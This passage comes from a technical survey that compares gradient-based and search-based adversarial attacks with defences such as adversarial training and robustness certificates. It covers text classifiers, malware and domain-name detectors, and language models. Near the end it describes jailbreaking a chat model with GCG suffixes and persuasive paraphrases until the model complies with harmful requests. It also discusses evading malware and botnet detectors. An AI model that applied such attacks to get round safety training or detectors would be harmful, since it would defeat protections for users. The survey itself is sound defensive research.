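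High overlap doesn't mean that the meaning survives. In the same test, HotFlip scored only 38.1 for similarity in meaning, while TextFooler scored 84.1. HotFlip changed few words, but its replacements could reverse the opinion. Crowd workers who read samples from HotFlip, TextFooler and the one-at-a-time attack found that all three lost some of the original sentiment. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by flipping the sentiment.

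Even with the same number of edits, which attack does more damage depends on the texts. Xu and colleagues let HotFlip and TextFooler change one word each. On short restaurant reviews, TextFooler lowered accuracy by 10 points and HotFlip by 4. On longer reviews, HotFlip lowered it by 7 points and TextFooler by 4. On single sentences from film reviews, HotFlip cut accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, and TextFooler cut it to 49.9%. HotFlip was also faster, taking 0.6 seconds per long review compared with TextFooler's 8.0.

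*Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) compares HotFlip with two rounding attacks and with the paper's own method, DILMA. For each input, DILMA adjusts a language model until it generates a version that fools a substitute classifier trained on half of the data. It doesn't need access to the target classifier. The targets were small recurrent networks.

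Their score divides each success by the number of words changed. An attack that always succeeds with two edits scores 0.5, the same as one that succeeds half the time with one edit. On four text tasks, HotFlip scored 0.62 to 0.84 and beat every other method on each task. The better rounding attack, which moves the embedding of a randomly chosen word along the signs of the gradient, scored 0.57 to 0.66. The best version of DILMA scored 0.47 to 0.60.

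The scoring rule favours HotFlip here because DILMA makes more edits. On film reviews, DILMA changed 1.97 words on average and HotFlip 1.04. DILMA lowered the probability of the correct class slightly more than HotFlip did on question classification (0.56 compared with 0.53) and by the same amount on film reviews, but HotFlip still lowered it clearly more on news.

Fursov and colleagues also attacked classifiers that predict a bank customer's age group from a list of card transactions, where the symbols are transaction categories and amounts. The rounding attack that uses the signs of the gradient made 0.33 edits on average, so rounding returned at least two thirds of the inputs unchanged. The attack scored 0.18, while HotFlip scored 0.83. But when rounding produced a new symbol, the prediction changed more than half the time. The attack's main weakness was that it rarely changed the input,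 as we would expect from the half-distance argument when steps are small. A larger step might have helped considerably.

### HotFlip on pretrained language models

A year later, *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) reported the opposite order. It attacked RoBERTa, a much larger pretrained language model, with a small recurrent network as the substitute. On film reviews, HotFlip lowered accuracy from 94% to 92%, and the best version of DILMA lowered it to 53%. On requests to a digital assistant, HotFlip lowered it from 89% to 80%, and the best version of DILMA to 57%.

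The experiment can't establish that HotFlip fails on large language models. Fursov and colleagues don't say which model's gradients HotFlip used. If they came from the substitute, as DILMA's did, this was a transfer attack, not a white-box one. The attacks also made different numbers of edits, and accuracy alone doesn't reflect the advantage of making fewer.

Hou and colleagues ran a cleaner test with TextGrad, which combines the two image attacks by taking PGD steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss. Every attack could change at most 25% of the words. The table shows success rates against BERT, another pretrained language model. The greedy search tests replacements on the classifier and uses the same candidate words as TextGrad. The "mixtures" column shows results for the attack by Guo and colleagues.

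| Task | HotFlip | Greedy search | Mixtures | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 56.1% | 87.8% | 85.7% | 93.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (large dataset) | 54.4% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| The same question (small dataset) | 45.5% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 48.1% | 68.0% | 63.5% | 70.5% |
| News topics | 49.3% | 60.4% | 70.3% | 74.5% |

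Against RoBERTa on film reviews, HotFlip succeeded on 23.3% of the texts, much less often than on domain names but far more often than in the 2021 DILMA experiment. There, accuracy fell from 94% to 92%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 2%. Differences in settings can evidently change HotFlip's success rate by a factor of ten on the same task and type of model.

Across the five tasks and three language models, HotFlip had the lowest success rate of all the attacks in 13 of 15 cases, probably partly because it relies on the gradient's estimate. TextFooler chooses its candidates similarly, by distance between word embeddings, but checks their effect on the classifier. It succeeded on 82.8% of film reviews against BERT, compared with HotFlip's 56.1%, and on 69.4% against RoBERTa, compared with 23.3%. This agrees with Lei and colleagues' earlier results on checking candidates. The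 comparison is imperfect because the attacks also differ in other ways, such as their filters for similar meaning.

The comparison between TextGrad and the greedy search is the most informative because they share their candidate words, so the difference in their results comes mainly from the search. TextGrad did better in all 15 cases, by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Gradients can therefore help on text even when the alternative checks each candidate exactly. But TextGrad samples many strings at every step and can restart from new random points, so some of its lead may come from extra computation.

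On news topics, however, a query attack called BBA slightly outperformed TextGrad against BERT, succeeding on 74.7% of texts. BBA's texts were also much more natural, as measured by a language model.

### White-box access and extra attempts

Guo and colleagues tested their mixture attack on three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and XLM. On four tasks that classify articles or reviews, the attack reduced the models' accuracy from between 87.6% and 99.2% to below 8% in every case. BERT's accuracy on news topics fell to 2.5%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 97% for the attack. Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.3% for the same attack on the same task and type of model. They allowed the attack to change at most 25% of the words, a limit the original attack doesn't have, and this probably explains much of the gap.

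Guo and colleagues compared their gradient-based attack with methods that use no gradients. They ran the search on GPT-2, sampled strings from the result, and tested these on BERT using only its predicted labels, which is less access than the attack usually has. On news topics, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 10.6% for the best competing attack, and took half as many attempts. This is a strong result for the gradient-based search because the competing attacks had access to the classifier's scores.

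On restaurant and other business reviews, the transferred attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 4.7% for the white-box attack, even though the white-box attack used BERT's own gradients. More attempts and looser limits evidently mattered more here than full knowledge of the model. The transferred attack drew up to 1,000 strings per text, ten times as many as the white-box attack, and its texts were less similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.83 compared with 0.92.

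Yefet and colleagues' attack on code2vec had a top success rate of 94%, the same as HotFlip's with one swap on domain names, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. code2vec chooses among a large number of possible names, and any wrong name counted as a success, while the domain-name detector has only one wrong answer. Their slightly lower rate for forcing a specific wrong name is a closer equivalent, although the attacker there has to hit one label out of many. Neither rate on code can be used to rank gradient-guided renaming against PGD or Carlini-Wagner, which would need a rounding step that always returns a legal variable name.

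## Comparative experiments on hardened classifiers

Almost every attack beats an undefended domain-name detector, which makes the attacks hard to rank. Hardened detectors separate them more clearly. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst input the attacker may submit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

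Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $P(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to the input $x$. The defender approximates the inner maximum by running an attack, then trains on the attack's output. With symbolic inputs, the defender must also decide whether $P(x)$ contains perturbed vectors, finished strings or both.

### Three training schemes for domain names

Drichel and colleagues tried all three options. A detector that withstands every perturbed vector also withstands every name, because each name corresponds to one of the possible vectors. But most of those vectors don't correspond to any name, so training on them may waste part of the network's capacity.

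The first scheme uses equal numbers of perturbed vectors from each of the five embedding attacks. For every batch, the researchers drew a new perturbation budget uniformly at random, between 0.5 and 89.8 in $L_2$ and between 0.01 and 1 in $L_\infty$. They did not use the largest budget throughout because random starting points would then have little connection to the original names, and because earlier research had found that training at one budget gives less protection at others. For Carlini-Wagner, they drew the confidence parameter between 0 and 100. As the detector hardened, the attack stopped finding adversarial vectors at high settings, so they set the parameter to 0 half the time.

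Because the $L_2$ budgets are drawn uniformly, only about 2.5% of them are below 2.7, the average distance of one HotFlip swap. Most of the PGD vectors in training could therefore be much farther from the original name than a single swap, although Carlini-Wagner also produces some small changes.

The second scheme uses finished domain names. It divides 256 adversarial names into seven roughly equal parts, one for each embedding attack, one for HotFlip and one for the white-box version of MaskDGA. It then divides each embedding attack's part among the six rounding methods, with about six names for each combination. HotFlip makes a random number of swaps between one and ten.

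The third scheme, joint adversarial training, alternates at random between batches of vectors and batches of names. Drichel and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). They usually stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved, but they dropped this rule here because the loss tended to rise for several epochs before it fell.

### What still gets past the detector

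The table shows false-negative rates on one of the five data splits, the only one for which Drichel and colleagues report all three schemes.

| Attack | Rounding | Trained on names | Trained on vectors | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD $L_\infty$ | Brute force, cosine | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| PGD $L_\infty$ | Cut-off, $L_2$ | 69% | 42% | 44% |
| PGD $L_\infty$ | Cut-off, $L_\infty$ | 20% | 15% | 17% |
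| PGD $L_\infty$ | Cut-off, cosine | 56% | 71% | 66% |
| PGD $L_2$ | Brute force, $L_2$ | 94% | 88% | 59% |
| PGD $L_2$ | Cut-off, $L_2$ | 61% | 31% | 29% |
| Binary AutoAttack $L_2$ | Brute force, $L_2$ | 86% | 97% | 80% |
| Binary AutoAttack $L_2$ | Cut-off, cosine | 44% | 36% | 72% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Brute force, $L_2$ | 25% | 96% | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Brute force, $L_\infty$ | 25% | 98% | 26% |
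| Carlini-Wagner | Brute force, cosine | 32% | 81% | 34% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Cut-off, cosine | 11% | 33% | 13% |
| MaskDGA, white-box | None | 66% | 98% | 77% |

HotFlip did best against the jointly trained detector, with 96% of names evading detection. It reached 99% against the detector trained only on names. Both detectors had been trained on HotFlip's output.

PGD's success now depends heavily on the rounding method. Against the jointly trained detector, its $L_\infty$ version with brute force reached 94% with cosine rounding, 75% with $L_2$ and 45% with $L_\infty$. With cut-off, it reached 66%, 44% and 17% respectively. The same attack produced the vectors in all six cases, so a study that tested only one rounding method could have found PGD very strong or very weak.

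Carlini-Wagner never got more than 34% of names past the jointly trained detector. Training on vectors alone hardly helped against Carlini-Wagner when the attacker chose the length by brute force. This fits the suspicion, based on results for the undefended detector, that much of the attack's success came from unusually long names. Training on finished names includes many long names labeled "malicious", while training on vectors includes few exact character embeddings at positions beyond the end of a normal name.

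With cut-off and cosine rounding, training the detector on vectors even made Carlini-Wagner more successful. On this split, the attack got 12% of names past the undefended detector and 33% past the one trained on vectors. This is probably because the hardened detector withstands small perturbations, so the smallest successful perturbation is larger and more of it survives rounding.

Averaged over all 32 attacks, the false-negative rate was about 52% after joint training, 56% after training on names and 62% after training on vectors. But an attacker can choose the strongest single attack, against which joint training only reduced the rate from about 100% to 96%. Trying several attacks on each name might raise the rate further.

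Drichel and colleagues argue that the highest success rates look worse than they are, because an attack that can change a name without limit will eventually produce names that really do look benign, and a detector should let those through. After hardening, the successful names became more like benign ones in length and mix of characters. The argument is convincing for PGD, which can rewrite the whole name, but less so for HotFlip, whose few swaps often leave part of the generated name in place.

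### Leaving attacks out of training

In practice, a detector will also face attacks that its defender didn't anticipate. Drichel and colleagues simulated this with a leave-one-group-out test. They trained 13 more detectors with the joint scheme, each time leaving out one embedding attack, one rounding method, HotFlip or MaskDGA, and tested each detector against the missing group. Examples from the remaining attacks replaced the omitted ones in the training batches, so the number of adversarial examples stayed the same.

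| Attack | Rounding | In training | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | None | 96% | 99% |
| MaskDGA, white-box | None | 77% | 92% |
| PGD $L_\infty$ | Brute force, cosine | 94% | 96% |
| PGD $L_\infty$ | Cut-off, $L_2$ | 44% | 44% |
| PGD $L_2$ | Brute force, $L_2$ | 59% | 77% |
| PGD $L_2$ | Cut-off, $L_2$ | 29% | 46% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Brute force, $L_2$ | 25% | 24% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Brute force, cosine | 34% | 33% |

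Leaving HotFlip's output out of the training data raised the attack's success by only three points, so the detector's weakness against HotFlip isn't mainly a failure to generalise to attacks it wasn't trained on.

The detector learned to resist Carlini-Wagner without training on it. The rounding method may matter more here than the attack. Leaving brute force with cosine rounding out of training raised the success of Carlini-Wagner with that rounding from 34% to 97%, but none of the other four splits showed a drop in robustness that large.

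A second anomaly is harder to explain by what the detector had seen in training. On two of the five splits, leaving $L_\infty$ PGD out of training made the detector much more robust against binary AutoAttack. With brute force and $L_2$ rounding, for example, the $L_2$ version's success rate fell from 80% to 29%. On the other three splits, the jointly trained detector already resisted binary AutoAttack about as well. It also resisted perturbed vectors, which got past it 100% of the time on the first split. Drichel and colleagues conclude that training had settled in different local optima, which are sets of weights that no small adjustment improves.

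Two training runs can therefore differ by about 50 percentage points against the same attack for reasons unrelated to the training scheme. The four-point average advantage of joint training over training on names is far smaller and comes from one split, so it could easily be chance. Drichel and colleagues recommend attacking every hardened detector again before using it, and suggest that a different balance between vector and name batches might give more consistent results.

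### Real strings or perturbed vectors?

*HotFlip*, the paper that introduced the attack, reports that training on the attack's own adversarial strings protected a character-based news classifier much better than training on perturbed embeddings. HotFlip with beam search succeeded on 98.2% of articles against the normally trained classifier. Adding perturbed embeddings to the training data reduced this to 87.4%, and adding HotFlip's adversarial examples reduced it to 69.3%. Adding examples from an attack that queries the classifier with random character changes reduced it only to 95.6%.

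The training examples came from a faster approximation of the attack used in the test. It computed the gradient once and made all the best swaps at the same time, changing 20% of the characters, rather than running a beam search. Training and testing used only swaps because insertions and deletions took much longer to generate. The paper attributes much of the remaining 69.3% attack success rate to the training attack being weaker than the test attack.

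On domain names, the detector trained on vectors often did better than the one trained on names. Against PGD and binary AutoAttack with cut-off, it did better in at least 10 of the 12 combinations. This seems odd at first, because the detector trained on names had trained on exactly these attacks in their finished form.

The results mostly agree when compared on the same kind of test attack. *HotFlip* tested its classifiers only with character swaps. Among the complete domain-name results, MaskDGA is the closest match because it also uses the gradient to swap characters. It got 98% of names past the detector trained on vectors but 66% past the one trained on names. Training on real strings therefore worked better against character swaps in both studies, while training on vectors worked better mainly against attacks that start from vectors.

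The perturbation budget might explain some of the remaining difference. *HotFlip* adapted its vector training from a method by Miyato and colleagues that takes a single gradient step of limited size, whereas the domain-name detector trained on five stronger attacks with budgets up to the whole embedding space. This stronger training could well be why vector training looked better on domain names, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even these budgets gave almost no protection against MaskDGA.

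The type of network probably matters less. Drichel and colleagues found similar robustness in a recurrent and a convolutional detector, and the news classifier combines these two designs. But neither study isolates any of these factors. A proper test would train one network on HotFlip strings and another on PGD vectors, then attack both networks with both methods under the same limit on edits.

HotFlip's success also fell much further on news than on domain names. The difference in input may be the main reason. A news article contains many clues to its topic, so a classifier can learn not to rely on any one of them. A domain name has few characters, and changing some of them can remove much of the evidence. Another possible reason is that HotFlip generated all the adversarial examples for the news classifier but only a seventh of those for the detector.

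### Retraining without a new attack

Fursov and colleagues also measured attacks on small text classifiers before and after hardening them by retraining with 5,000 adversarial examples. The table shows their score per changed word, first before retraining and then after.

| Attack | News | Questions | Film phrases | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.78 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.27 | 0.84 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.21 |
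| Signs of the gradient, then rounding | 0.66 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.02 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.03 |
| DeepFool, then rounding | 0.48 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.59 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.03 |
| DILMA with sampling | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.40 |

HotFlip had the highest score on all four tasks before retraining, but DILMA with sampling had the highest on all four afterward. The rounding attacks nearly stopped working on three of the tasks after retraining.

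These scores probably don't measure how well the attacks would work against the retrained classifiers. Fursov and colleagues report one edit count per attack because the count was the same before and after retraining, but a new search against the retrained classifier would almost certainly have made different edits. The researchers seem to have reused the old strings or regenerated them from an unchanged substitute model. A white-box attacker would compute new gradients on the retrained classifier, as in the HotFlip paper, where the attack still succeeded on 69.3% of articles.

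Old HotFlip examples are also easy to learn. In the examples Fursov and colleagues print, HotFlip repeatedly inserts the same few words, such as "fear" and "origin". They trained a separate network to tell adversarial texts from normal ones. Given one text of each kind, it ranked the HotFlip text as more suspicious 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for DILMA with sampling. The retrained classifiers may have learned to recognise the words HotFlip often inserts without becoming much more robust in general.

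### Hardening malware detectors

Malware detectors are a harder case for the defender because generating realistic training examples is so slow. In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, hardened networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. They used three attacks that keep the program working:

- The attack by Kreuk and colleagues appends bytes that it finds by rounding perturbed embeddings. It follows the signs of the gradient, which makes it the closest relative of PGD here.
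- In-place replacement rewrites instructions without changing what the program does.
- Displacement moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.

The two attacks on code work much like HotFlip. They generate a harmless rewrite and keep it if the change in the embeddings points in the same general direction as the gradient, which means the estimated gain is positive.

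A full in-place attack took more than an hour on average. At that speed, generating four examples for each of 55,000 training batches would have taken 31 years. Lucas and colleagues cut the iterations from 200 to at most 10, made the code faster, and ran over 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. Training then took one to ten days.

They tested the hardened detectors with attacks of up to 200 iterations on 100 malicious files that the detectors had not seen. In the best runs, the success rate fell from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place replacement, and from 84% to 30% for appended bytes. These drops are far larger than the drop in HotFlip's success rate on domain names, even though the training attacks were much weaker than the test attacks. The attacker has less freedom here, since the file must keep working, and displacement and appending can enlarge it by at most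 5%.

Adversarial training worked much better when the training examples were chosen with the gradient. After Lucas and colleagues trained on random displacements, the displacement attack still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on displacements chosen with the gradient. For appended bytes, the figures were 79% and 30%. Training on random in-place changes gave no protection. *HotFlip* reports the same pattern for news classification, where training on random changes hardly helped.

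Training against larger attacks didn't give more protection. Training on files with 1% extra bytes also helped against attacks that added 3% or 5%. For displacement, including all three sizes in training made little difference. For appended bytes, it reduced the share of ordinary malware that the detector caught from 96% to 17% (at a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless files), so the appending attack became more successful than before hardening.

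Lucas and colleagues also trained on files altered by their Greedy method, which changes a file's most influential bytes to misleading values without checking whether the program still runs. The new values are valid bytes, but the file is usually broken. This training reduced the success rate of displacement attacks by 26 percentage points, of in-place replacement by 16 and of appended bytes by 36. It also lowered the detection of ordinary malware from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training on working files caused. A 2024 follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes Greedy training as far less effective than full adversarial training.

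When the detector was trained on all three attacks together, displacement succeeded 14% of the time, in-place replacement 13% and appended bytes 21%. Training on displacement or in-place replacement alone worked better against that one attack, but combined training worked better against appended bytes. The combined detector also caught 49% of files altered in unfamiliar ways, such as by renaming sections of the file, compared with 23% for the original detector.

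### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, hardened much larger classifiers, built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included spam filtering and labelling film reviews. Their main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a descendant of HotFlip. GCG appends ten tokens to the text, then repeatedly uses the gradient to list promising swaps, tests these with forward passes through the model, and keeps the best. HotFlip's estimate doesn't include this test.

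Each round of hardening generated 200 adversarial examples against the current classifier and added them to a pool. The classifier then trained on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some normal. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The hardened classifiers were also robust to a stronger version of the attack.

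Classifiers hardened against adversarial tokens at the end of a text also became more robust to tokens inserted 90% of the way through, especially the larger classifiers. None became reliably robust to tokens at the beginning. The classifiers had apparently learned to discount misleading text mostly near where it had appeared in training.

More computation helps both attackers and defenders, but it helps attackers more. For a fixed model and success rate, Howe and colleagues found that the computation an attacker needs grows roughly as a power of the defender's, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation for training would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Larger models started from a better position, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued. Foth and colleagues found that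 adversarial training also made graph transformers substantially more robust, and that these flexible networks could benefit from it more than simpler graph networks.

*MixAT* (2025) makes the most direct comparison of training on vectors, strings and mixtures of the two. It tests several kinds of training on the same language model, Zephyr-7B, which should refuse harmful requests. An attacker rewrites a request or adds tokens to it until the model complies. The table shows success rates for GCG and for an attack that paraphrases the request persuasively. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack in a larger set succeeds.

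| Training | GCG | Paraphrases | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Perturbed vectors | 12.5% | 25% | 67.5% |
| GCG strings | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases or perturbed vectors | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed vectors around paraphrases | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

Training on one kind of string gave nearly complete protection against that kind and little against the other. Training on vectors gave moderate protection against both. This supports the explanation that the *HotFlip* result and the domain-name results differ largely because the test attacks were different.

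The two mixed schemes did much better on the last measure. The first alternates between strings and vectors, as joint adversarial training does on domain names. The second, which is MixAT itself, first paraphrases the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. With $R(x)$ for the paraphrases of $x$ and $B(x)$ for the vectors within a fixed $L_2$ distance of $x$, the two schemes train on

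$$R(x)\cup B(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigcup_{x'\in R(x)} B(x').$$

MixAT thus covers vectors that are close to an adversarial string but far from the original request. All the attack results are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 requests. If so, the two mixed schemes differ by only three requests, too few to show which is better. Both beat training on vectors or strings alone by a much larger margin, at least 45 percentage points. Nobody has tried the second scheme on domain names, where it would mean perturbing the embeddings of HotFlip's output.

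### What certificates add

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't find an adversarial example. Carlini-Wagner got at most 34% of malicious names past the jointly trained domain-name detector with any one rounding method. Judging by that result alone, up to 66% might be safe from every attack. But HotFlip got 96% through, so at most 4% can be safe, and a better attack could reduce that to zero.

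A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no change within a stated constraint alters the classifier's answer, whether the attacker uses PGD, HotFlip or a method not yet invented. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, changing a few symbols can't overturn it.

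Suppose the input is a string of bits, and we make noisy copies of it by flipping each bit with a probability of 20%. The classifier labels 95% of these copies "malicious". An attacker now flips one bit of the input. The noise affects the other bits as before, so we only need to look at the changed one. It has its original value in 80% of the copies of the original input, but in only 20% of the copies of the altered input.

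In the worst case for the defender, the "malicious" votes are concentrated where the altered input has few copies. They then include all copies with the original value, which account for 80 of the 95 percentage points. The other 15 points come from copies with the flipped value and make up three quarters of that group. After the attack, the share of "malicious" votes is therefore at least

$$0.2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

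The majority holds, so no single bit flip can change the answer. With two flips, the same reasoning guarantees only 35%, so the certificate fails, although the classifier might still be right.

Nobody can compute the 95% exactly for a real network. Bojchevski and colleagues estimate it from random samples and use a cautious lower limit, so the certificate holds with a high probability that the defender chooses. The calculation needs only the classifier's outputs and works for any network. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the length of the input, because only the changed bits matter.

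With a flip probability of 1%, the classifier would have to label about 99.5% of the noisy copies "malicious" to certify the result against even one flip. More noise lowers this requirement but can destroy the information the classifier needs. The problem is clear in graphs, where most pairs of nodes have no edge. In a citation network with 2,810 nodes and an average of six edges per node, flipping 1% of the entries would add about 28 random edges to each node. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges, and give the attacker a separate budget for each.

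A certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, whose predictions can differ from those of the original network, and only up to a fixed number of changes. A botnet operator can rewrite the whole name, so a certificate for one or two swaps would rule out little beyond the smallest HotFlip attacks. Insertions are also hard to cover, because a single one can shift every later character and count as many changes. Random noise could also make benign names look like generated ones, which might greatly reduce the detector's accuracy.

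## Experiments that change the constraints

A certificate covers only a stated set of changes, and an attack's success rate also depends on which changes the researchers allow. Several groups have kept an attack fixed, or nearly so, and varied its constraints. Changing a constraint can move the success rate by more than 70 percentage points, far more than the usual gap between two attacks.

### From characters to words

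In an early example, *HotFlip* first attacks a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, but not to turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. It fooled the network on more than 90% of articles, even when only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence counted. With the threshold at 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's answer from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

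The paper then applies the attack to whole words, where a single swap can easily reverse the meaning, using a convolutional network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A replacement needed a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and had to be the same part of speech, but it couldn't be another form of the same word. The attack also couldn't replace stop words (very common words such as "the"). Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, about 2% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. In one, a negative review called "Enigma" a good name for a film, and replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the label.

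The fall from over 90% to 2% can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the network, the task and the number of edits also changed. Networks that read characters may also be easier to fool. A network that reads words typically treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, while one that reads characters computes a separate vector for each string, and changing a single letter can move that vector a long way. When the attack changed "local" to "loral", the words with the nearest vectors included "moral" and "coral".

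Xu and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They describe no similarity rules for their version of HotFlip, which reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on film-review sentences from 78.8% to 30.1% with one swap per text, a success rate of about 62%. The networks in the two experiments still differ, but both read whole words and label film reviews, so the similarity rules probably account for most of the difference between 62% and 2%.

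### Tightening the rules for meaning and grammar

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports a cleaner experiment on TextFooler, the attack that replaces words with similar ones and checks the effect on the classifier. TextFooler has rules meant to preserve meaning, but many changes that alter the meaning still pass them. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When people rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree", the average score was 3.28.

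Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its constraints. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a similarity of 0.98 between encodings of the original and altered sentences. They chose both thresholds using human ratings. A grammar checker also rejected any change that introduced an error.

The table shows success rates against BERT on five tasks. The last three columns show the rates when one of the strict constraints was dropped and the others were kept.

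| Task | Original rules | Strict rules | No word rule | No sentence rule | No grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| The same question (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

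The strict rules cut the success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. The rule on similarity between individual words had the largest effect, and the grammar checker added little once the other two rules were in place. The texts also improved, with average scores for preserved meaning rising from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on the three tasks with human ratings. People asked whether film-review sentences were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time with the original rules and 58.8% with the strict ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

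A low success rate under strict rules could mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the search misses them. Morris and colleagues also ran a much more thorough search under the same rules, using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best ones. On film-review sentences, it used an average of 4,432 queries to the classifier, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search, but raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The strict rules evidently leave few adversarial examples to find. They probably also exclude some alterations that preserve meaning, since a fixed similarity threshold won't accept every good paraphrase.

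The choice of rules also affects adversarial training. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences with its original rules, and 825 with the strict ones. Adding the larger set to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on normal sentences, while adding the smaller set slightly raised it. One likely reason is that many examples in the larger set had changed meaning but kept their old labels. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

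### Comparing searches under equal rules

When Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler's search and the genetic search from an older attack the same rules, the genetic search did better in both tests. With TextFooler's original rules, it succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the older attack, which made its search look better, but it had also used a looser rule for swapped words, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

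Changing the search moved the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the rules moved it by more than 80. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser rules. This is plausible, but they didn't run the two searches under the older attack's rules, and the older attack's texts scored even lower for preserved meaning than TextFooler's (2.70 compared with 3.28).

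Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended this comparison to many more searches. They built three search spaces, each with a source of replacement words and a set of rules, and ran every search in all three:

- The first takes replacements from nearby points in a word-embedding space that keeps antonyms apart.
- The second uses HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning.
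- The third uses WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms.

All three spaces require the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, and the old and new texts to have a similarity of at least 0.9, although the measure of similarity varies. The embedding space also requires a similarity of 0.9 between the two words.

The targets were BERT and a recurrent network. The table shows some of the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each entry gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack. The first three searches change words one at a time in a fixed order and differ only in how they choose that order. Particle swarm optimisation keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly mixes each with the best ones found so far.

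| Search | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% / 61 | 72.3% / 279 | 53.9% / 118 |
| Words ordered by gradient size | 33.2% / 55 | 77.6% / 189 | 53.7% / 94 |
| Words ordered by the effect of deleting them | 33.7% / 189 | 91.9% / 364 | 54.3% / 238 |
| Greedy search | 39.5% / 810 | 93.2% / 3,668 | 63.2% / 1,480 |
| Beam search, width eight | 42.7% / 5,546 | 95.6% / 19,810 | 67.3% / 9,674 |
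| Particle swarm | 47.2% / 20,279 | 96.6% / 62,346 | 74.9% / 28,971 |

The best and worst searches within a column differ by 17 to 24 points, while the same search varies by 42 to 58 points along a row. Random order with HowNet's replacements beats particle swarm with embedding neighbours, 72.3% to 47.2%, using about one seventieth as many queries. A researcher who introduced a poor search together with looser constraints could easily report the search as an advance.

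The query budget also affects the ranking of search methods. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries per review, searches with a fixed word order did best at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length if a search reconsiders every word after each change, but only linearly if the order is fixed. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed order for long texts or limited time, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

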